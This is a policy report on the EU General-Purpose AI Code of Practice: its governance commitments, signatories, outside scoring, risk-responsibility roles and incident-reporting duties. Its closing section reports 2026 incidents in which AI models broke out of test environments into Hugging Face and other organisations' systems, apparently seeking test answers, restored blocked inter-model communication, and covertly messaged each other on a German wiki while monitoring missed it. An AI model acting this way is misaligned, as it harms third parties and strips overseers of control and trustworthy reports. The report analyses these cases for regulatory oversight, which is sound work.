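# The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice: what became of Working Group 4's governance commitments after August 2025

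## What Working Group 4 wrote, and when it became binding

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of rules that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. It covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which can perform many different tasks and which companies build into many products. The transparency and copyright chapters are for every provider of such models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of the most advanced ones. Working Group 4, one of four groups that drafted the Code, was responsible for the part of the Safety and Security chapter on company governance, which covers who in the company is accountable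 for risk, what the company must document and what it must tell the regulator.

### The legal duties behind the Code

Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a GPAI model to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers. Providers must also give companies that build on the model the information they need, maintain a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training.

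Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, meaning risk specific to the most advanced models and large enough to affect the EU market or society as a whole. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the models against theft and attack. The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about five to fifteen providers would have these extra duties, but warned in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

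Article 55 leaves most of the procedure open, and the Code supplies one. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a provider that signs and follows it gets a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than one that proves compliance by another route. However, the Code's stated objectives, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces in *Code of Practice*, include the caveat that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

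Working Group 4's text never became binding law, although Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act did. If a signatory (a provider that has signed the Code or one of its chapters) breaks a commitment, it loses some of its evidence of compliance with the Act, but it has not necessarily broken the Act.

### From sixteen commitments to ten

Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, chaired Working Group 4, which covered "governance risk mitigation for systemic risk". Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung were vice-chairs. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed eight measures on this subject: executive and board responsibility for risk, yearly checks on a company's own safety rules, independent expert assessment, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, notifications to the AI Office, documentation, and publication. The chairs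 attached open questions to nearly every measure, including what counts as a serious incident and who is fit to act as an outside evaluator.

Two further drafts followed, in December 2024 and March 2025. The chairs received 427 submissions to an initial consultation, then 354 survey responses on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The third draft had sixteen commitments for models with systemic risk, nine of them under governance. The final chapter has ten, five of them on governance. The table shows what became of each governance commitment and of the commitment on the Framework, the document in which a company sets out how it manages systemic risk across its models.

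| Third draft, March 2025 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| II.1 Safety and Security Framework | Commitment 1 |
| II.8 Model Reports | Commitment 7 |
| II.9 Adequacy assessments | Measure 1.3, under Commitment 1 |
| II.10 Responsibility allocation | Commitment 8 |
| II.11 Independent external assessors | Measure 3.5 and Appendix 3.5, under risk analysis |
| II.12 Serious incident reporting | Commitment 9 |
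| II.13 Non-retaliation protections | An example in Measure 8.3 |
| II.14 Notifications | Measures 1.4 and 7.7 |
| II.15 Documentation and II.16 Public transparency | Commitment 10 |

The number of commitments fell mostly because some were merged, but some substance was also lost. The clearest loss is protection for whistleblowers. In the European Commission's third draft, signatories promised not to retaliate against any worker who gave the authorities information about systemic risks. The chairs called this requirement "modest" and had added it partly because the EU's whistleblower directive does not apply to providers with fewer than 50 employees. The final text lists non-retaliation only as the last of seven examples of what a healthy risk culture might look like. The directive still applies where it did before, but the chairs seem to have thought this insufficient, since their closing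 statement listed whistleblower protection among the remaining legal gaps and urged the AI Office to open a dedicated reporting channel. The final text gives outside evaluators stronger protection than employees, because signatories promise not to retaliate against evaluators for their testing or for publishing their findings, as long as they follow certain rules of conduct.

The final chapter also dropped the third draft's requirement that companies send the AI Office assessments of models still in development. Under that draft, a company would have sent an assessment within four weeks of notifying the AI Office of a new model, covering its expected capabilities, testing plans and any risks that might arise before release. The company would also have sent updates during development if those risks were significant. The final chapter requires only a general assessment of the Framework, which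 a signatory need not send to the AI Office unless asked. It partly makes up for this by requiring each report on a released model to describe how the company plans to develop that model over the next six months.

The publication requirement narrowed in stages. The second draft required companies to publish their Frameworks and Model Reports, with redactions. The third required publication only where necessary to assess and mitigate risk, a change the chairs made "to better align with the AI Act". The final text keeps that condition and requires only summaries.

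Some changes were stricter on companies. The chairs had removed the duty to check whether a company was following its own Framework from the third draft, after providers complained about paperwork. The final chapter restores that duty and requires signatories to record each departure from the Framework and the reason for it. It also again requires a new report every six months for the most capable models, whereas the third draft required one only after a material change. Companies must keep incident records for five years instead of three.

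The commitment on responsibility became stricter in one way and looser in others. The third draft let a company satisfy it by following an existing standard, such as ISO 31000 on risk management. The final chapter drops that option and includes only a recital noting that signatories may be able to rely on international standards. But the internal audit function no longer has to be organisationally independent of executive management, and the audit work need only be "appropriate".

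### What the surviving commitments require

Under Commitment 1, a signatory must write a Framework that describes how it assesses and mitigates systemic risk, which levels of risk it will accept, what safeguards each level requires, and when it expects its models to reach the next level. It must confirm the Framework, meaning obtain the internal approvals, within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The Act allows two weeks for that notification, so the signatory has at most about six weeks after learning that a model qualifies. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It must reassess the Framework at least every twelve months after a model's release, and sooner if it has reason to think the Framework is failing.

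Under **Commitment 7 (Model Reports)**, a signatory must write a report for the AI Office on each model, explaining in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The report must include all relevant evaluation results, at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators. A signatory that used no outside evaluator must justify this. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days. If a signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, it must finish the updated report before releasing the change.

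**Commitment 8**, on responsibility, requires a signatory to define who oversees systemic risk, who manages it, who supports and monitors that work, and who gives assurance that it is adequate, at all levels from the board to operational teams. The signatory must also give these people sufficient staff, money, information and computing power. The commitment has no deadline of its own, but the Framework must describe how these responsibilities are allocated, so the Framework's deadlines apply in practice.

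**Commitment 9** requires signatories to track and document serious incidents involving their models and report them to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The first report is due two to fifteen days after the signatory learns that its model was involved, depending on the harm. Signatories must also look for incidents, for example in media and police reports, and tell users and downstream companies how to report them.

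**Commitment 10** covers documentation and publication. A signatory must keep records of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safety mitigations for at least ten years after release, and give them to the AI Office on request. It must also be able to show its key decisions on risk. It must publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, but may leave out sensitive commercial information. This commitment is the loosest of the five because it has no publication deadline and the company makes the first judgement about what is necessary.

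### The timetable

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 applied to every new model from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the year between as a grace period for providers to work with the AI Office on meeting the standards. A company that released an advanced model during that period still had to comply with the law.

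Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This exception covers OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the chairs named as typical of the class when they published the chapter. It probably matters less with each new release, because companies replace their leading models often.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act but did not change these dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement could begin, according to the law firm Cooley. Its main change to the timetable was to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. A SAIG timeline from before the formal adoption listed the general-purpose model duties among the parts that kept their original dates, and the Luxembourg business federation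 FEDIL, writing after adoption, still dated them from 2 August 2025. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### Who signed

The AI Office invited providers to sign on 17 July 2025. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies had done so by 1 August. The Commission's page, which it updates as it confirms signatures, lists 21 signatories of the full Code. The Commission does not explain the difference. The 21 include four large technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM) and six companies known mainly for their models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs). The other eleven are ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Bria AI, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. If the chairs were right to expect five to fifteen providers to have systemic-risk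 duties, the Safety and Security chapter has practical force for only some of these signatories.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, as it had announced on 31 July (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security...*, 2025). It therefore took on all of Working Group 4's commitments, but has to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

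Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said on 18 July that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Kaplan added that this over-reach would "throttle" the development of frontier models in Europe. The Commission says the Act binds a provider whether or not it signs. Meta therefore did not have to follow the specific deadlines and documentation requirements of the Safety and Security chapter, but it still had to show by some other adequate method that it met the law. According to Kroet, companies that did not sign could also expect more inspections.

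## The signatories' first frameworks and what outside reviewers found

Signatories send their full Frameworks to the AI Office but do not have to show them to anyone else. The public sees a mix of older safety policies, summaries, and reports companies release with new models. Outside reviewers have to judge the companies on these texts.

### What the signatories published

Several signatories had safety policies before the Code existed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared the Code's governance measures with company policies as of November 2025. The table gives the policy versions that paper listed for signatories, plus a document OpenAI published in 2026.

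| Company | Document | Date | Relation to the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | 15 April 2025 | Older than the final Code |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Older than the final Code |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | 20 August 2025 | Later than the Code |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Later than the Code, but a new version of an older policy |
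| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Public summary of OpenAI's Framework under the Code |

The dates of the xAI and Google documents do not show that either company wrote its policy for the Code. Meta, which refused to sign, also published a new version of its policy on 14 July 2025, four days before it announced its refusal. A published safety policy is therefore weak evidence that a company follows the Code. The comparison does not cover Microsoft, Amazon or Mistral AI, although other reviewers scored Microsoft's policy in 2025.

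OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is explicitly linked to the Code. It is the public summary of a fuller document that OpenAI must give the AI Office, and also the framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires. OpenAI (2026) announced it about nine weeks before enforcement could begin, and wrote that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. A company could also have started from the Code itself. The AI evaluation group METR did so in its *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example for a hypothetical developer that draws mainly on the Code's Safety and Security chapter.

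On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), a statement on how its practices match EU rules. It lists testing before release, outside experts who probe the models for weaknesses, and public reports on major releases, and presents them as long-standing practices. It does not address the Code's commitments individually, so it adds little evidence of compliance to what the May document already offered.

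### Where OpenAI's summary departs from the Code

The Code seems to have widened what OpenAI's public policies cover. In April 2025 the company had removed persuasion from its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, and planned to handle it through usage rules and misuse investigations, according to the policy's change log. It had also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of topics for further research. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The 2026 summary addresses all four.

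Its treatment of manipulation is thin, however. For each of the four risks, the Code requires measurable tiers of danger, defined by what a model can do, and an estimate of the probability and severity of harm. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", sets out no tiers for it, and estimates probability and severity only for the other three risks. It argues that monitoring after release deals with influence operations better than testing beforehand. That may be right, but the Code makes no exception for manipulation. Signatories may replace tiers with other criteria only for risks outside the four.

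A smaller difference concerns the six-monthly updates to Model Reports. The Code waives an update if the model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) and affordances (such as the tools it can use) have not changed. OpenAI promises to decide every six months whether an update is necessary, and considers it unnecessary if capabilities have not "materially" changed. If a model began to behave differently without becoming more capable, the Code would seem to require an update, but OpenAI's wording might not.

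OpenAI may also need to revise its tiers for cyberattacks. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, so that the company has planned for the next level of danger. OpenAI's summary has three tiers, and the third describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold of the Preparedness Framework, and described Astra's abilities in terms very similar to the third tier's. If Astra belongs in that tier, OpenAI needs a fourth to meet the Code.

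The full Framework may deal with some or all of these points. Only OpenAI and the AI Office can check.

### What the public can see

Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary. Even then, a company need not publish a Framework summary if all of its models are "similarly safe or safer", meaning that they meet the Code's tests for being no riskier than a model that already counts as safe. Nor must it publish a summary of the Model Report for any individual model that meets those tests. A published Model Report summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards, but only at a high level.

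The AI Office gets much more. According to the chapter text hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a company may redact a Model Report only where national security law requires it. The full report explains how the company decided to go ahead with the model and whether outside evaluators influenced that decision. It also compares the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when testers draw out everything it can do. Article 78 of the Act requires the AI Office to keep this material confidential. OpenAI writes a Model Report for each model its summary covers and publishes "details" of the assessments in system cards, the public reports that accompany its releases.

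The detail in such reports is hard to compare across companies. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, found that providers test for biological risk with different methods, baselines and reporting formats. It also found that they test mainly for ordinary public release, and less consistently for programmes that give trusted users special access. The AI Office has the same difficulty even with unredacted reports, because the Code leaves much of the method to each company.

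*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from the system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This choice is cautious because it risks overstating the danger, and OpenAI disclosed it. But a company that counted refusals as failures would report lower scores for an equally capable model. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where such judgements arise, and that companies explain their choice at each one. This would make reports easier to compare without requiring every company to test the same way.

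### How outside reviewers scored the policies

The earliest baseline is *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative released the day after the final Code. They matched passages from the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, to the commitments in the Code's third draft. They did not score the companies, and stated that the mapping did not indicate legal compliance.

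Later in the year, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety policies that twelve companies had published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The paper came from SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. For each criterion, it gave every company a score, supporting quotations and suggested improvements.

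Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Both are signatories. The median was 18%. The reviewers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score of a hypothetical company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
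| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Governance, the subject of Working Group 4, had by far the largest gap between the median and the ceiling. This suggests that most companies could improve by copying a competitor's existing arrangements, whereas better risk analysis may depend on methods not yet developed. Dedicated executive risk officers and internal auditors were especially rare. The median score for an executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, and Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25% each for mentioning a related role. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

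Several of the other weaknesses concern things the Code now requires. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks they had not already identified, for which the Code requires open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, while the Code requires justified criteria for acceptable risk. The reviewers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. The Code requires a changelog giving reasons for every Framework update, but the company need not publish it. OpenAI has promised to publish its reasons for material changes within 30 days.

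The reviewers were also concerned about policies that measure risk against what competitors do, because standards could then fall across the industry. OpenAI's April 2025 policy allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI announces the change, and that it stays more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit how far OpenAI can lower its requirements, but for most of them, OpenAI itself judges whether it has complied.

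The scores rate companies' public policies against criteria that follow an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and others, so they should not be read as degrees of compliance with the Code. Campos also co-wrote the evaluation, which means SaferAI helped to design the standard it applied. Stelling and colleagues note that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that companies may do more or less than they write down. They add that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The evaluation is good evidence that public policies were too vague for outsiders to hold companies to them, but much weaker evidence about the documents that signatories gave the AI Office.

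### Who answers for systemic risk under Commitment 8

Commitment 8 covers the roles that the reviewers found missing. Measure 8.1 divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities and describes an arrangement for each. A signatory that adopts all four arrangements, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to fulfil the measure. It may organise itself differently, but must then show that it fulfils the measure.

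**Risk oversight** means supervising the company's whole process for assessing and mitigating risk. The board or another suitable independent body does this work. To benefit from the presumption, the company assigns it to a specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to an independent council.

**Risk ownership** means managing the risks, including responding to serious incidents. It goes to the executives who run the activities that create the risks, such as the head of research or the head of product. They assign parts of it to the managers below them.

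**Risk support and monitoring** means helping the risk owners and checking their work, which includes carrying out risk assessments. This job must go to at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development. Otherwise, the executive checking whether a model is safe enough could be the one under pressure to release it.

**Risk assurance** means telling the board whether the company's processes are adequate. A head of internal audit or someone similar is responsible for this, supported by an internal audit function or its equivalent and, where appropriate, by outside reviewers.

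The Code has lighter requirements for small and medium-sized companies. They can give oversight to one board member, and the board can periodically review the company's risk processes instead of relying on an audit function.

Under Measure 8.2, the company's management bodies must oversee the resources that these people receive. Computing power is one of these resources. A safety team needs it to run tests and may have to compete for it with the teams that train models. Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture, which is harder to check because the measure gives only examples: leaders explain the Framework to staff, employees can challenge decisions about risk, and anonymous surveys show that people feel able to raise concerns.

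On 28 October 2026 the Commission published a study of the commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The catalogue entry names no individual authors, only DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, which includes the AI Office. The study interprets the commitment through its wording, legal context and purpose. It also applies the general EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile*, which favours readings that give a rule practical effect. It then compares the three measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries and recommends what companies should do first under each. It provides a detailed checklist only for Measure 8.1, because it finds that this measure most needs clarification.

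The study does not appear to be binding. It offers recommendations on a voluntary code and cannot make the Code's commitments stricter, though it could influence what the AI Office considers adequate. Signatories have agreed to read the chapter in line with any AI Office guidance on the Act, but it is unclear whether the study counts as guidance. It came almost fifteen months after the legal duties first applied, so companies had to write their first Frameworks without it.

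### OpenAI's roles as a worked example

OpenAI's public documents show that matching a real company to the four responsibilities can be difficult. The 2026 summary has less than a page on the subject and refers readers to an appendix of the 2025 policy for more detail. The table combines the two.

| Responsibility | Roles in OpenAI's documents | Missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Board of OpenAI Ireland Limited; the parent's Safety and Security Committee | Whether the Irish board can stop a release |
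| Ownership | The chief executive or a delegate, who makes final decisions | Any duty on the heads of research and product; who leads the response to incidents |
| Support and monitoring | Safety Advisory Group | An executive with this job who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | "Ongoing legal and compliance reviews" | A named person, an internal audit function, a line to the board |

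OpenAI names its Irish subsidiary as the provider of its models in the EU and gives the subsidiary's board the task of overseeing systemic risk "for EU purposes". Under the 2025 policy, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release a model. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the parent organisation's board, can review such decisions, and the parent's board can reverse them. Neither document gives the Irish board a similar power. The Irish board may therefore have little control over release, the most important decision, unless OpenAI's unpublished internal rules give it more.

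The Safety Advisory Group comes closest to filling the support and monitoring role. It reviews the evidence on each model, assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, and recommends whether to release. But the company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can make decisions without it. The 2026 summary also mentions a chief compliance officer, a general counsel and a chief information security officer, but only as people who can propose changes to the document. Any of them might be independent enough of research and product work to satisfy the Code. Anthropic probably does better here, given its score for documenting a role similar to an executive risk officer.

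Assurance is the least developed of the four. OpenAI has outside audits of its information security, but neither document describes an equivalent for its management of systemic risk. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from inside the company. Their findings could provide some of the external assurance described in the Code. The assessments would not replace someone who reports to the board on whether the whole process is adequate, including who makes decisions and on what evidence.

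The 2025 policy makes the company's leadership responsible for funding the work, but neither document describes how a board checks that the funding is sufficient. The documents cover culture in more detail. Employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. They can also report suspected breaches of the policy, which OpenAI commits to track and investigate as appropriate. The Code's examples of a healthy culture include reporting channels that staff use and surveys showing that staff trust those channels, but neither document gives figures for use or trust.

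## The incident reports of summer 2026

Most of what signatories tell the AI Office is confidential, but accidents sometimes become public. Three such accidents in summer 2026 tested Commitment 9, which covers reporting serious incidents.

### What a signatory must report, and when

The Code takes its definition of a serious incident from Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission issued draft guidance on the term in September 2025, but that guidance concerns a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*,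 2025).

Cybersecurity breaches are not on the Act's list. The Code adds them and gives them their own deadline.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
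| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

This addition leaves some doubt about whether companies must report breaches that cause no other harm. The glossary of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing reading of the Code, so a company could argue that a breach is reportable only if it also leads to one of the harms in the Act. But the Commission and the AI Board endorsed the Code with the five-day deadline in it, which suggests that they expect companies to report breaches.

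Each deadline runs from the day the signatory learns of its model's involvement, so it may fall long after the incident. The signatory needs only a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm, not proof. It may miss the deadline only in "exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not define.

The first report must give the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, the signatory's response, and any action the signatory recommends to the authorities. While the incident is unresolved, the signatory must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report, due within 60 days of resolution, adds an analysis of the root cause, including any safeguards that failed, and any related patterns the signatory has noticed, such as near misses. An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has adopted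 measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to deal with the systemic risk, so the signatory has some control over when the 60 days begin.

In a recital to the chapter, signatories accept that the relevant records may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they learn of an incident. They must therefore have a process for keeping such records in place before an incident occurs. They must also look for incidents in research papers, social media and incident databases.

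In November 2025, the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving models with systemic risk. A company can file before it has all the answers, as long as it records what is missing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes this as a duty to report what is known. A recital also establishes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Without that assurance, a company that only suspected an incident would have a strong reason to wait for legal advice before filing. The recital does not give the company immunity, and the AI Office can still investigate what the company reports.

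### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. The two models broke out of the test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a major platform for sharing AI models, looking for the test answers, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026). Fortune (2026), citing Hugging Face's account, reported that the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July and that most of the models' 17,600 actions failed.

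Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July it announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and had gone to the police, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts.

OpenAI seems to have told the Commission shortly before that. On 31 July a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed it of their incidents "bilaterally" before the public knew. The quotation comes from an unsigned online article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also says that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office.

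If the break-in was a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code's timetable works out as follows.

| Step | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Attack begins | 9 July |
| Attack ends | 13 July |
| Hugging Face announces the attack, source unknown | 16 July |
| OpenAI learns that its models were involved | By 21 July; exact day unconfirmed |
| OpenAI tells the Commission | By 21 July; exact day unconfirmed |
| OpenAI announces its models' role | 21 July |
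| First report due | Five days after OpenAI learned: between 14 and 26 July |
| First update due, if the incident is unresolved | Four weeks after the first report: 23 August at the latest |
| Final report due | 60 days after resolution; date of resolution unconfirmed |

If OpenAI learned of its models' role on 16 July or later, a report on 21 July was on time. If it already knew on 13 July, when the attack ended, the report was due by 18 July. It is unclear from the official's remark whether OpenAI's first contact with the Commission contained everything a first report requires. In any case, the first report was due in the last weeks of the grace period, while the updates and the final report were more likely to fall due after enforcement began.

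The final report should also cover events before July. At a security conference in August, two OpenAI employees said the company had earlier discovered its models sharing information with one another in ways it had not authorised. OpenAI stopped the sharing, but a model that was still running restored it within two days, which eventually led to the break-in. Küsters writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary from the think tank CEP, that the monitoring system meant to catch such behaviour had missed it for about two months. Commitment 9 requires signatories to keep records of events like these so that they can later explain an incident. OpenAI has published a technical report on the case, with a list of key events and plans for tighter network access, better monitoring and a central process for responding to incidents. It includes some of the information that a final report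 to the AI Office would contain.

### Anthropic's models and three outside organisations

In the days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its test runs. It announced on 30 July that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to Faegre Drinker's briefing, Anthropic had told the models they were in a closed simulation, but a setup error had given them internet access.

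Anthropic seems to have learned of these incidents only through the review, so its five-day deadline would have started running between 21 and 30 July. The Commission official's remark suggests that Anthropic told the Commission before 30 July, but the exact day is unconfirmed. The Code lets a company cover several similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the first. It is unclear whether Anthropic filed such a report or informed the Commission less formally.

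### OpenAI's agents on a German wiki

The wiki incident happened before the attack on Hugging Face but came to light later. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents began writing on DSEwiki, a dormant German-language wiki for programmers, and they used it for about two months to pass messages to one another. Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026), which carries an AFP report, puts the number at about 18,000 messages.

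Two outside researchers found the activity by searching the open web. OpenAI already knew about it but had not disclosed it, according to *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026). The findings came out on 4 September. The next day, OpenAI confirmed the incident, called it a case of misalignment (a model acting in ways its developer did not intend), and promised a framework for disclosing such events.

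News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that on 7 September the Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, answering questions about the wiki, said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, took the report to be about the wiki and added that Regnier would not give its date. But Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Both accounts seem to be based on the same remarks, in which Regnier warned that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". One outlet may have misunderstood which incident the report concerned. If OpenAI did report the wiki incident, only the report's date could show whether it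 did so on time.

It is also doubtful that any deadline applied. The agents stole nothing, and no one has shown measurable harm. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, pointed out that the Code sets no deadline for such events. The gap is notable because loss of control over a model is one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. Under the Code, a loss of control that causes no serious harm is at most a near miss, and signatories must report near misses only when they are connected to a serious incident. The wiki incident might therefore belong in OpenAI's final report on Hugging Face, if the same behaviour contributed to both.

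### Whether the duty covers unreleased models

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption survived this year's amendments and appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Küsters argues that the Hugging Face incident therefore probably falls outside the reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c), which concerns models on the market, because the test was internal and the model was unreleased. OpenAI's technical report describes the main model as an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release. Küsters considers the gap structural, since companies run their most demanding tests before release. In aviation, by contrast, independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as those involving certified aircraft.

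Other parts of the Act support a broader duty. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. Under recital 115, a provider should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The Code is more explicit, as Commitment 9 applies to incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which, according to the chapter's first recital, includes development before a model goes on the market.

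These passages do not settle the question. Article 55(1)(b) is about assessing risk, and the separate paragraph on reporting does not mention development. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot override an exemption. The Code cannot extend the Act either, although a signatory that did not report an incident with an unreleased model would break its own commitment. The Code's wider scope therefore matters for OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed it, but not for Meta.

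The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this limit probably does not bring an escaped model back under the Act. The Act defines such testing as a trial outside the laboratory to gather data, and neither company planned for its models to reach real systems. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute nevertheless told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and operates in the real world.

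The Commission has not ruled out a similar view. It told MLex that internal use of a model, including the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident individually. Recital 97 of the Act gives this some support, because it excludes models used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green lawmaker who helped negotiate the Act, replied that a case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty".

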